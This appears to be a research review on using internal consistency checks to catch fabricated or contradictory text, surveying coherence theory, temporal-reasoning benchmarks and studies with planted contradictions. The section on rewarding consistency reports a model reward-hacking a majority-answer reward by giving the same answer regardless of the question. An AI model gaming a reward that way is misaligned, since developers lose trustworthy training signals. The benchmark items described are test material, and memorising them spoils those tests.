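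The odds start at 1 to 39. One report raises them to 41 to 39, a probability of 51%. A second independent report raises them to 1,681 to 39, or 98%, because two people guessing would rarely pick the same year. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at 51%.

Lewis thought that each witness must have at least some credibility for their agreement to support a claim. Laurence BonJour argued that independence was enough. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved that Lewis was right under the standard definition of independence. A report that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true multiplies the odds by 1, so any number of such independent reports leaves the odds unchanged. Some philosophers avoid this result by defining independence or credibility differently.

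A generated biography usually fails Lewis's conditions. The same model produced all forty statements, with the earlier ones as input to the later ones, so their agreement is like that of a witness who has read the rest of the testimony. If Marlow never existed, the model also has no information about her. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, likewise limit their claim to independent and partially reliable sources. When information from such sources fits together, they argue, our confidence in it should rise, other things being equal.

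Even with good sources, a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true. The encyclopedia attributes to the same two philosophers a proof that compares two sets of three claims. The first set is more probable than the second when the sources are weak, and less probable when they are stronger. A measure of coherence based only on the claims must rank the two sets the same way in both cases, so it will sometimes rank the less probable set higher. Olsson later proved a similar result in a different way. These proofs concern claims that support one another, which is a stronger property than consistency. A timeline check tests only consistency, so passing it is even weaker evidence of truth than coherence is.

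Other philosophers draw a more favourable conclusion. Simulations by Staffan Angere showed that, for most established measures of coherence, higher coherence usually went with higher probability. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, argue that coherence is probably the best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is missing. Relying on coherence is reasonable for a model's account of a well-documented person, since the model has learned from real sources about them, but it is little help with Marlow.

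*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (2024) proposes one remedy, which is to combine consistency with established facts that every acceptable account must match. If a reader could confirm that Voss died in 1956, that would rule out many otherwise possible versions of Roth's life. The check would then be partly external, but it still wouldn't test claims unconnected to that date.

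### The case for using internal checks

An internal check can work when there is no outside source to check against, as with a private diary or a forecast. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program stronger than any human player, by turning or mirroring the board in ways that should not affect the result. In some positions, the program's estimate of a player's chance of winning changed by up to 69 percentage points. A beginner can see that at least one of the estimates is badly wrong, even though no human knows the correct estimate.

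Checking internal consistency also takes little computation. Once a biography's dates are in a table, an ordinary program can test them almost instantly. By comparison, the original version of VeriScore, a program that splits a response into claims and searches the web for evidence on each, took about two minutes per response. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cut this to less than five seconds by running many steps at once, but the program still needed a search engine and a large language model. A reader can also verify the result of a consistency check without trusting the program, by adding up the years in Roth's life.

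There is some evidence that consistency and accuracy go together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found a strong correlation between them across a range of forecasting systems. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a method that made forecasts more consistent also reduced their average error score by about 9%, from 0.152 to about 0.138. This makes sense if the forecasts already contain some information. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, changing these to 60% and 40% may cancel part of the error. But two invented dates in Marlow's life contain no information about a real person, so making them agree brings neither closer to the truth.

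### What happens when developers reward consistency

The main argument against relying on internal checks is that developers can train models to pass them. A model trained to avoid contradictions might invent more consistent biographies.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can have roughly this effect. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play patients, students and conversation partners, rewarding it when another model judged that a line fitted the character's description. Consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% in the student role and 37.6% in the patient role, though the characters were still imaginary. The researchers warn against assuming that consistent characters accurately represent real populations, and note that their reward may penalize reasonable changes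 of mind. Their tests covered traits such as mood and learning style more than dates, so the evidence for timelines is indirect.

Training on consistency can help at first and then do harm. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B mathematics problems and rewarded whichever answer it produced most often. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at roughly double its starting level. But on one of the training sets, accuracy began to fall after about 400 to 600 steps, because the model had learned to get the full reward by ending with the same answer almost regardless of the question. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) warns of a similar outcome when a model has to mark objects in a video, because its answers agree perfectly if it marks nothing every time.

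A model writing a biography could do the equivalent by leaving out the dates. Chen, Kulikov and their co-authors found that a reward for factual precision alone made responses much shorter and less detailed, since a response with one fact, if correct, scores as high as one with fifty correct facts. They had to add rewards for detail and relevance. Such rewards are hard to get right even with outside evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with five published methods, including Chen and Kulikov's, and found no significant overall improvement on a common set of tests. The rewards had favoured format, length or brevity. A reward for consistency alone would do even less to keep a model's claims true.

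*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that training a model for coherence will not usually make it settle on a consistent falsehood, because most falsehoods conflict with what the model learned from its original data. This may protect against conspiracy theories about famous events, but it does little to prevent a made-up biography of an imaginary nurse, because nothing in the data conflicts with it.

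Recent work on mathematics suggests that the danger is greatest when errors follow a common rule. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) examines why training on a model's own majority answers works as well as it does, using five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In its experiments, errors on different problems pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. In a separate test, reversing up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the overall direction of training unchanged, but reversing the same share by a common rule changed it. A habit of filling gaps with plausible years would probably act like a common rule, because it would affect every biography in a similar way.

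Training a model to pass one consistency check may leave other checks useful. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make its forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Serious violations of that rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between answers to differently worded versions of a question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The experiment used prompting, not training, but it suggests that developers should keep some constraints out of the reward and use them only for testing.

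If training removed most contradictions from fabricated accounts, an alarm could become evidence that an account is true. Suppose 30% of accounts are fabricated, and the alarm goes off for only 1% of those but still goes off for 2% of true accounts because of honest copying errors and unusual lives. An alarm would then lower the probability of fabrication from 30% to about 18%.

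## Benchmarks of temporal reasoning

To find the contradiction in Daniel Roth's life, a checker has to read in the text that Helen Voss signed his doctorate, calculate that he received it in 1958, and combine this with her death in 1956. Benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, test all these skills, but usually one at a time. Recent models are very good at combining facts already put into a clear form, but much worse at working out the order of events from a story.

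### What the questions look like

Most questions about time belong to one of four types.

- Date arithmetic. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveBench*, state that George W. Bush was president of the United States on 11 July 2007 and ask who held the office 2,130 days later. That day was 10 May 2013, so the answer is Barack Obama.
- Event ordering. The same benchmark names two past office-holders, such as Bush and Obama, and asks which came first.
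- Duration. A question of this type might say that Edith Marlow worked near Amiens from March 1915 to June 1917 and ask how many months she spent there (27).
- Interval relations. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, give facts such as "A after C, B during C" and ask whether A is after B. It is, because B ends before C does and A starts after C has ended.

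The question about Bush also requires knowing who was president in 2013, so a model that adds up the days correctly can still fail.

### The older benchmarks and the role of knowledge

Many recent studies build on four benchmarks. TempReason (2023) contains questions about how events relate in time. TimeBench (2024) combines ten existing question sets. TRAM (2024) has more than 500,000 multiple-choice questions on date arithmetic and the order, frequency and duration of events. Test of Time (2025) uses generated facts about events with artificial names, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory.

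The newest scores on these tests come from small, cheap models. In November 2026, *When 1+1 ≠ 2* reported that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite answered 95.2% of TRAM's multiple-choice questions correctly and GPT-5 Nano 89.4%. Their scores fell to 67.0% and 43.6% when they had to write short answers instead. On Test of Time, they scored 66.9% and 32.0%, but that benchmark's scoring program also marks an answer wrong if it cannot read the format. Both models date from 2025, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

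Designers of these benchmarks usually separate questions that need arithmetic from questions about meaning, such as what "before" implies. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether these are separate skills. They trained six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on either the arithmetic or the meaning questions from TRAM or Test of Time. On average, accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on new questions of the same type from the same benchmark. On questions of the same type from the other benchmark, it changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. A general improvement in date arithmetic should have raised both scores.

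The researchers also used GPT-4o to rate how much each question required each of 18 abilities, including numerical reasoning, logic and several kinds of knowledge. Training on questions about time mostly improved the models' everyday knowledge, social science knowledge and reading comprehension, even when the researchers chose the training questions for their arithmetic or logic. They then trained the models on 428 hard reasoning questions unrelated to time. The models improved at numerical and logical reasoning, but their average accuracy on questions about time barely changed (−0.06 points).

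Abbood and colleagues conclude that knowledge is the main driver of scores. This may reflect the questions more than temporal reasoning, because few of them were hard to reason about. Among 8,530 training questions, numerical reasoning was the single greatest demand in 15 and logic in one. The study also covers only small models, but it is still a good reason not to treat a high score on TRAM as proof that a model can test a timeline. General knowledge helps a checker apply rules about lifespans and careers, but knowing the list of American presidents does not help it check claims about the imaginary Marlow.

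### Calculating with dates

Checking Roth's biography takes only sums such as 1931 + 17. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* introduces CivilTime-Bench, a benchmark of much harder cases. For example, on the night the clocks go forward, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. Other questions involve the International Date Line or Nepal's time, which is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of Greenwich. One test used 500 questions that a language model wrote to sound natural and people then checked. Without worked examples, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% correctly and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 57.8%. The open models with usable results scored between 10.2% and 28.0%.

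Such cases matter for an alibi that depends on the minute of a phone call between two countries, but hardly ever for a biography dated by year. The study's training experiment is more relevant to a date checker. The researchers trained several open models on 60,011 questions generated by a program from templates. The four models with usable results scored 74.6% to 86.6% on new questions of the same kind, but 36.6% to 45.2% on the natural-sounding questions. A model that seems to have learned calendar arithmetic may therefore still fail when the same problem is written in ordinary prose.

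Clearer instructions about the format did not reliably improve accuracy. When the model Phi-4 was reminded of the required format and the rules of clock time, the share of template questions it gave valid answers to rose from 74.6% to 97.8%, but the share of correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%.

Date format also affects accuracy. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) put 750 questions into five languages and wrote the dates in four formats in each. The formats in their benchmark, MultiTempBench, include "2023-07-03", "3rd of July 2023" and dates in the Islamic and Chinese lunar calendars. GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the only proprietary one with reported accuracy, averaged 62.7%. It scored 70.0% in German and 51.7% in Hausa, a West African language with far less text online. Several smaller models scored below 10% in Hausa.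 The prompts asked only for a final answer, so the models could not write out their steps, which makes date arithmetic harder.

One possible cause is the way models split text into short pieces called tokens. Gemma 3, for instance, splits the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three pieces. In Hausa, models that split dates more heavily did much worse at date arithmetic (a correlation of −0.97), while in English there was little relationship (−0.17). These correlations don't establish that splitting causes the errors, and only two of the five languages counted as short of training data. The scores are also somewhat rough. GPT-4o scored only 54.3% in English, although the German questions were translations of the English ones. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and it agreed with the majority of human graders in 87% of a sample.

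A checker that leaves the arithmetic to an ordinary program avoids most of these problems.

### Combining facts that are already clear

*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested 32 models on the rules for combining relations in time and space. One part of the benchmark covers Allen's 13 relations between periods. For all 169 pairs of these relations, models must work out how X can relate to Z, given how X relates to Y and Y to Z. Another 26 questions ask for the inverse of each relation and for the relations it can turn into if the periods shift slightly.

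GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, answered 193, 193 and 192 of the 195 questions correctly in three runs with high reasoning effort. Only one of its seven mistakes was among the 507 answers that required combining two relations. Models could have memorised Allen's table of combinations, which was published in 1983. Cohn and Blackwell tested this on OpenAI's o1 by replacing the names of the relations with invented words, and it did about as well as before.

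The amount of reasoning made a much bigger difference. On the whole benchmark, GPT-5 scored 90% with an average of 4,149 tokens per question, and GPT-5.2 with its default settings scored 89% with 1,845. GPT-5.1, released between them, adjusts its amount of reasoning to suit each question. It scored 22% with an average of 24 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues tested longer chains of facts. Their program, TRACE, generated 1,200 puzzles with 3 to 16 events, the largest of which state about 60 relations. A model had to answer yes or no and list its steps, and a solver then checked every step. Averaged across difficulty levels, the share of correct answers with entirely valid steps was 83.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 79.8% for GPT-5-mini. On the largest puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.5%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell to 60.5%, mainly because its reasoning exceeded the length limit.

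Many other answers were correct even though at least one step failed the check. These made up 13.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, bringing its total accuracy to about 97%. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, only 41% of answers had valid steps throughout, and another 28% were correct without them. Zhou and colleagues call this "spurious guessing". The label is a little harsh, because their solver rejects a step unless it is as precise as the facts allow. If the facts imply that A is before B, the true but weaker statement "A is before B or meets it" counts as an error. But guessing does help in this format. The program can generate questions about 13 relations for each pair of events, and the answer is yes for only one of them, so a model may often be right just by answering no.

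TRACE never tests whether a model can find a contradiction, because the program discards any puzzle whose facts cannot all be true.

### Reading the order of events from a story

Questions in QSTRBench and TRACE state the relations, which stories rarely do. In October 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether models can work them out from prose, using the 360 narratives in which they had labelled every pair of events. The narratives have a median of 17 events, or 136 pairs, and only 22 of the 360 mention a year or a day of the month. For each narrative, the models received the text and a list of its events, and had to fill in a grid with one of Allen's relations for every pair in both directions. All five models came from the cheaper tiers, and the experiment cost less than nine dollars.

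| Model | Macro-F1 | Pairs answered | Correct, of those answered | Conflicting pairs | Complete timelines that are satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.270 | 60.0% | 75.3% | 0.3% | 212 of 242 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.215 | 48.1% | 72.8% | 6.4% | 138 of 222 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.128 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 21.3% | 68 of 207 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.119 | 34.5% | 58.5% | 37.6% | 19 of 114 |
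| Mistral-Nemo | 0.003 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 90.1% | 1 of 4 |

The main score, macro-F1, gives rare relations as much weight as common ones. For each relation, F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all 13 relations. It is useful here because "before" is the right answer for 60.7% of the pairs. A program that always answers "before" has a precision of 0.607 and a recall of 1 for that relation, which gives an F1 of 0.755. It scores 0 on the other 12, so its macro-F1 is 0.755/13, or 0.058. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a much higher macro-F1 of 0.270, but it answered only 45.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 60.7% for the program.

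Much of this gap comes from the format. Each row of the grid must contain exactly one symbol per event. Even one extra symbol makes it impossible to match symbols to events, so the scoring program discards the whole row. It discarded 18.3% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's rows, and more than three quarters of the discarded rows were off by a single symbol. Long lists caused most of the losses. In narratives with up to 15 events, the three models that answered the most pairs filled in at least 96.8% of them. In narratives with more than 40 events, GPT-6-Luna lost nine in ten pairs.

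Sakhawat and colleagues later wrote a more forgiving scoring program that recovers the symbols whose position is certain. It raised the share of pairs answered by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 60% to 84% and its macro-F1 from 0.270 to 0.301. The model's accuracy was then about what it would get by always answering "before". The low scores therefore partly measure the ability to write out a large grid. A date checker doesn't need that ability, because it can use a much shorter list of events with their dates.

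The models also misread the stories. They almost never recognised that one period overlapped another (F1 of at most 0.07), and they struggled with flashbacks. In one narrative, the reader learns about an interview first, and only later that the job application "had actually been shortlisted in July", before the interview. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash put about 92% of the pairs it answered in the right order when the narrative, the list of events or both followed the true order, but only 73.9% when both gave the later event first. GPT-6-Luna showed a similar drop, to 71.1%. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite seems to have relied on the list, since it was usually wrong when the list reversed the true order.

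Obituaries often begin with the death and then go back to childhood, so a checker that follows sentence order could put a person's death before their school years. Explicit dates should prevent most of these errors in a biography. The risk is greater in a memoir that uses phrases like "by then my father had already left".

The researchers also tried to separate reading errors from errors in combining facts. If a model correctly places A before B and B before C but gets A and C wrong, it has failed to combine the facts it had. Among pairs of events at least two sentences apart, such cases made up 4.4% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's errors and at most 2.8% of the errors of the other models they analysed. The true share may be higher, because the count treats missing answers as errors and discarding a row also removes facts that the model could have combined. Still, when the models erred, they mostly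 lacked the right facts to combine, which fits the near-perfect scores for combining relations in QSTRBench.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

The researchers asked for every relation in both directions, which let them test consistency without an answer key. If a model places the wedding before the war, it should also place the war after the wedding. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke this rule in 0.3% of the pairs it answered in both directions, and Qwen3.7-Flash in 37.6%. The timelines DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed were also nearly as consistent as the researchers' own, with 87.6% satisfiable compared with 91.1%.

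But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was wrong on 24.7% of the pairs it answered. A model that places the events of a flashback in the order they appear in the text can produce a timeline that is consistent but doesn't match the story.

Sakhawat and colleagues then used a solver to make each model's answers consistent while changing as few of them as possible. This changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's existing answers by less than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 2.5 points, for Qwen3.7-Flash. Accuracy over all pairs rose by 5.8 to 13.9 points in the four models with enough answers to analyse, but almost all of this gain came from filling in pairs the models had left blank. Filling every blank with "before" worked better. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it gave an accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 59.1% for the solver. The solver had no information about which answers were likely to be wrong,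 so it couldn't identify mistakes that were consistent with the other answers.

This is a problem for any checker that relies on a model to read the text, because a misreading can hide a contradiction. Suppose the biography ends by mentioning that Voss died two years before Roth's doctorate, without giving the year. A model that follows the order of the sentences will place her death after the doctorate. The solver will then find nothing wrong with her signature.

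"Wrong" here means that the model disagreed with the human labels, which contain errors, including some that made 32 of the 360 timelines unsatisfiable. The researchers did not measure how often two annotators agree. In 665 pairs, at least four of the models gave the same answer and the label differed. Some of these labels are probably mistakes, but the 665 pairs are less than 1% of the total. Leaving out the 32 faulty narratives raised the best macro-F1 only from 0.270 to 0.290.

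### Impossible dates and unprompted checking

Most of these benchmarks contain questions about facts that the model can take as true. The table shows which skills the recent ones test and whether any of their questions involve an impossible date or time.

| Benchmark | Reading order from prose | Calculating | Combining | Impossible dates or times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSTRBench | no | no | yes | no |
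| TRACE | no | no | yes | no |
| Allen-network study | yes | rarely | yes | no |
| MultiTempBench | a little | yes | no | no |
| CivilTime-Bench | a little | yes | rarely | clock times that do not exist |
| EvolveBench | a little | yes | rarely | dates when nobody held the office |

EvolveBench comes closest to testing whether a model will object to a date. Zhu and colleagues asked models who was president of the United States on 1 December 1712, and who will be on a date in 2050. They counted only "Unknown" as correct. Of the 15 models they tested, GPT-4o did best, scoring 98.2% on questions with impossible past dates and 99.4% on those with future dates. Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 62.4% and 2.0%.

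A high score on this test can have more than one cause. Qwen2.5-7B scored above 95% on both kinds of question but recalled only about a third of the facts when the date was valid, so it may have often answered "Unknown" because it knew little. The test also depends on knowing when the presidency began, a fact about a particular office. A model could pass it and still miss the contradiction in Marlow's memoir, where both conflicting dates are in the text.

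EvolveBench also tests how models react to a mismatched date, by pairing a question about the past, such as who was president in July 2007, with a passage about the November 2024 election. GPT-4o took its answer from the irrelevant passage in 14.6% of cases and Phi-4 in 77.8%. When the dates were removed from the passage, GPT-4o's figure rose to 39.6%, so the dates had helped it to reject the passage. But a question that names a date directs attention to dates, whereas a request to shorten Marlow's biography does not.

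A good score on these benchmarks therefore shows that a model can reason about time when asked, but gives little indication of whether it will do so unprompted. Sakhawat and colleagues began their prompt by telling the model that it was an expert annotator of temporal relations. A user who wants a summary or a translation gives no such hint, so the model would have to put effort into a task nobody had set and pick out the two conflicting dates from dozens of possible pairs. The result for GPT-5.1 in QSTRBench suggests that a model can fail to put in that effort even when the question is explicitly about time.

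The benchmarks may even reward models for accepting the text as given, whereas someone editing Marlow's biography needs a model that questions it. In TRACE, the facts never conflict, so a model that accepts every stated fact is never penalized for doing so.

A model could be good at finding contradictions when asked but rarely check for them otherwise. Suppose it finds 95% of contradictions when asked, but checks for them in only one in ten ordinary requests. It would then catch 9.5% of the contradictions in ordinary use. Measuring the real figure requires texts that contain contradictions and prompts that do not mention them. A collection of stories with planted errors, such as FlawedFictions, cannot provide this figure if the prompt asks the model to look for the error.

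## Experiments with contradictions planted in stories

To measure recall, a researcher has to know how many errors a text contains, but nobody knows this for ordinary prose. One solution is to take a text with no known errors and add one. For instance, changing the date of Edith Marlow's memoir from 1925 to 1935 creates one contradiction in a known place. A researcher who does this to a few hundred texts and leaves as many others unchanged can count how many planted errors a checker finds and how often it flags an unchanged text.

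In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) planted contradictions in fairy tales, myths and other short stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. They call their collection FlawedFictions.

### How FlawedFictions plants an error

Language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo) do most of the editing, in five steps.

1. A model divides the story into three acts.
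2. It lists the facts that the first act establishes and scores how much each one matters later. The program keeps only moderately important facts, because changing a trivial one may have no effect and changing a central one may turn the story into nonsense.
3. A model rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
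5. A model looks at the changed lines and judges whether they contradict the rest. The program keeps the story only if at least four of five attempts find a contradiction.

In one story, a traveller eats in a strange house, the girls who live there go out, and he never sees them again. In the edited version, the girls are back in the room when two men carry in a corpse. In another planted error, refugees walk along a road on a "late October afternoon", and a few paragraphs later the same road has morning mist and blooming branches.

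At least three people then judged each planted error, and the researchers kept those that a majority accepted. About 70% passed, leaving 207 flawed stories. Adding 207 unaltered stories brought the collection to 414, with an average length of 731 words.

Models had two tasks. In the classification task, they labelled each story as containing an error or not. In the localisation task, they also had to quote the sentences containing the error and the sentences it contradicted. A localisation answer scored a point if it correctly found no error, or if it correctly found one and quoted at least one right sentence of each kind. A program that always answers "no error" scores 0.50 on both tasks.

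### Results for models and people

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. For comparison, nine undergraduate English majors read 50 of the stories, with three readers per story.

| Reader or program | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| o1 (medium effort) | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
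| GPT-4o (reasoning step by step) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Sentence-pair classifier | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the students were equally accurate, but the model found more of the planted errors and raised more false alarms. It flagged 83% of the flawed stories but pointed to the planted error in only 64%, so some of its correct verdicts were lucky.

Half of the stories contained an error. If only one in ten did, and recall and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 23% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's alarms would be correct, compared with 37% for the students and 73% for o1. An editor whose manuscripts are mostly sound might therefore prefer o1, even though it misses more than half of the errors.

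The sentence-pair classifier is a small model that compares every pair of sentences in a story and reports those that seem to conflict. It flagged every story with a planted contradiction and nearly every story without one, because many sentences seem to conflict when read out of context. The method would also fail on Daniel Roth's life, because no two statements in it contradict each other.

Longer stories were much harder. On 200 fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words, o1 had the best accuracy, 0.61, but found only 29% of the planted errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped to 0.56. It still flagged 77% of the flawed stories, but located the planted error in only 33%. The number of sentence pairs that could conflict grows quickly with length, from 780 in a story of 40 sentences to 11,175 in one of 150.

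More reasoning rarely helped. o1's accuracy was 0.71 at low effort and 0.69 at high. As o3-mini's reasoning grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 5,000, its accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63, but its localisation score fell from 0.52 to 0.47. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, improving from 0.66 to 0.73 with extended thinking. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and kept pursuing it.

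Reasoning seems to help much more when the conflicting facts are already in a list. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models received contradictory statements about the relative positions of imaginary places. The reasoning model o4-mini recognised the conflict in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 15%. As with the benchmarks of temporal reasoning, the hard part is probably extracting the facts from the prose.

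### False alarms

Many false alarms came from misreading a character's motives. In a Norwegian tale, a traveller's white bear chases trolls out of Halvor's cottage at Christmas. A year later, Halvor tells a troll that his "big cat" is still at home and now has seven kittens. Halvor is bluffing, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported an error because the bear belonged to the traveller.

Others came from miscounting time. In *Sleeping Beauty*, the princess sleeps for a hundred years. A countryman tells the prince that about fifty years ago he heard of her from his father, who had heard of her from the grandfather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred from this that she had been asleep for only fifty years. But she must have fallen asleep before the countryman heard the story, so his statement sets only a minimum, which is consistent with a hundred years. A solver given that minimum would not have flagged a contradiction.

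Models also flagged events that a story's genre allows. In an Indian tale, a talking dog dies and later appears in court to save his master. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged his return as unexplained, although ghosts are plausible in a story with talking animals.

People rarely made mistakes of this kind. They mostly overlooked details, probably because it is hard to keep a whole story in mind, which would explain their higher precision and lower recall.

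Annotators reviewed 37 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent false alarms, which were about stories with no planted contradiction, and agreed with eight. The researchers removed stories with confirmed errors before calculating the final scores, but errors that no model reported may remain.

### Lost causes in summaries and retellings

In the second part of the study, Ahuja and colleagues ran their best detector on stories that models had written. The detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second call to the same model to confirm each contradiction it flagged. To produce the stories, several models summarised 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each and retold the 207 shorter stories in a modern setting.

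The detector flagged 31% of the original fairy tales and at least 45% of each model's summaries, with the lowest rate for GPT-4o. For the modern retellings, the rate rose from 14% for the originals to 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% for GPT-4o-mini.

In one of the original tales, a dragon's brothers wake him partway through a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so in the summary the dragon is asleep for the year and also chasing the prince. In another tale, a merchant sells the same cat three times because it returns to his ship after each sale. GPT-4o-mini's summary left out the cat's returns.

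Both summaries state events that occur in the original but leave out what made them possible. A reader could resolve the contradiction by assuming that something woke the dragon, so it is weaker than the one in a memoir written after its author's death. Summarizing a true biography could create the same problem. If a summary of a scientist's life omits a second marriage, a child born after the first wife's death will look impossible.

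The detection rates include false alarms. The detector's precision and recall on the benchmark imply that it flags about 15% of untouched short stories and 31% of untouched long ones. It flagged the originals at almost exactly the same rates, so most of those alarms were probably false. Summaries of 1,000 words should then draw false alarms about 15% of the time. The detector flagged 45% of them, which suggests that many contain real errors, although prose written by models may trigger additional false alarms.

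Missing causes may be harder to detect than altered facts. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) planted flaws in the reasoning of climate-policy studies. A checker based on GPT-4o detected 89% of the flaws made by rewriting a statement but only 45% of those made by leaving something out. The 45% figure is rough because there were only 11 omissions.

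### Newer tests

Nobody seems to have published FlawedFictions scores for the leading models of 2026. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) used the stories to train models, but it repeats earlier results for large commercial models.

The closest test of a recent model uses ContraDoc, a 2024 collection of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories with planted contradictions. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combined it with step-by-step arguments, some of which contradict themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol had a balanced accuracy of 77.1%, the average of its success rates on contradictory and sound texts. A much cheaper model, jev, which only chooses between fixed verdicts, missed 49% of the contradictory ContraDoc documents.

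For comparison, *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o found 79% of the contradictions in ContraDoc and wrongly flagged 30% of the consistent documents, a balanced accuracy of about 75%. The two tests used different mixtures of texts, so they don't show how much models have improved. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-6-Sol for a verdict without an explanation, which may have lowered its score. The model's stated confidence was of limited use for telling correct alarms from false ones. Across the five kinds of error in the study, it stated at least 90% confidence in 69% of the cases it got wrong.

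Legal documents provide a test with more dates. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) generated 50 documents for an invented aerospace company and planted six types of contradiction. Twelve of the 48 contradictions within a document concerned time, as did 18 of the 56 between documents. In one case, one sentence makes unauthorised disclosure a breach from 1 March 2024, while another makes it a breach only from 15 May.

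People who rated the documents noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases. GPT-4o, which checked pairs of similar sentences, detected contradictions within documents with a recall of 76% and a precision of 74%. Combining its output with that of a sentence-pair classifier raised both figures to 89.5%. For contradictions between documents, the combination had a recall of 76.5% and a precision of 66%. Mantravadi and colleagues give no separate results for contradictions about time.

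### Contradictions that nobody asked about

In all of these tests, the model's task is to look for errors. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, also measured what happens when the model has another task. They took short descriptions of American taxpayers and planted 108 contradictions, such as a statement that Alice and Bob file their taxes jointly in a case where they file separately. Six models had to calculate the tax, or return no answer if the facts did not determine one. In a separate call, the same models had to say whether the facts were complete and consistent.

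| Model | Gave no answer when calculating | Reported a contradiction when checking | Sound cases wrongly reported as contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 77.2% | 4.4% |

The four models that were best at calculating tax usually returned the amount that was correct before the contradiction was added. The refusals that make Claude Sonnet 4.6 seem more careful probably reflect general uncertainty, because it also declined to answer 16.5% of the cases without a contradiction and got few of the rest right.

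Asking the model to check the text first, in a separate request, is an easy remedy and would probably also help when a model summarises or translates a biography. In the tax experiment, withholding the answer whenever the check reported a contradiction raised the share of contradictory cases left unanswered to between 70% and 83%, and lowered accuracy on cases without contradictions by at most 5.1 percentage points.

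Results differed by type of contradiction. The four best calculators reported 95% to 97% of conflicts about joint or separate filing, 78% to 83% of those about marriage, and 30% to 59% of those about dependents. Conflicts about dependents are often soft, since a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't meet the conditions for being a dependent.

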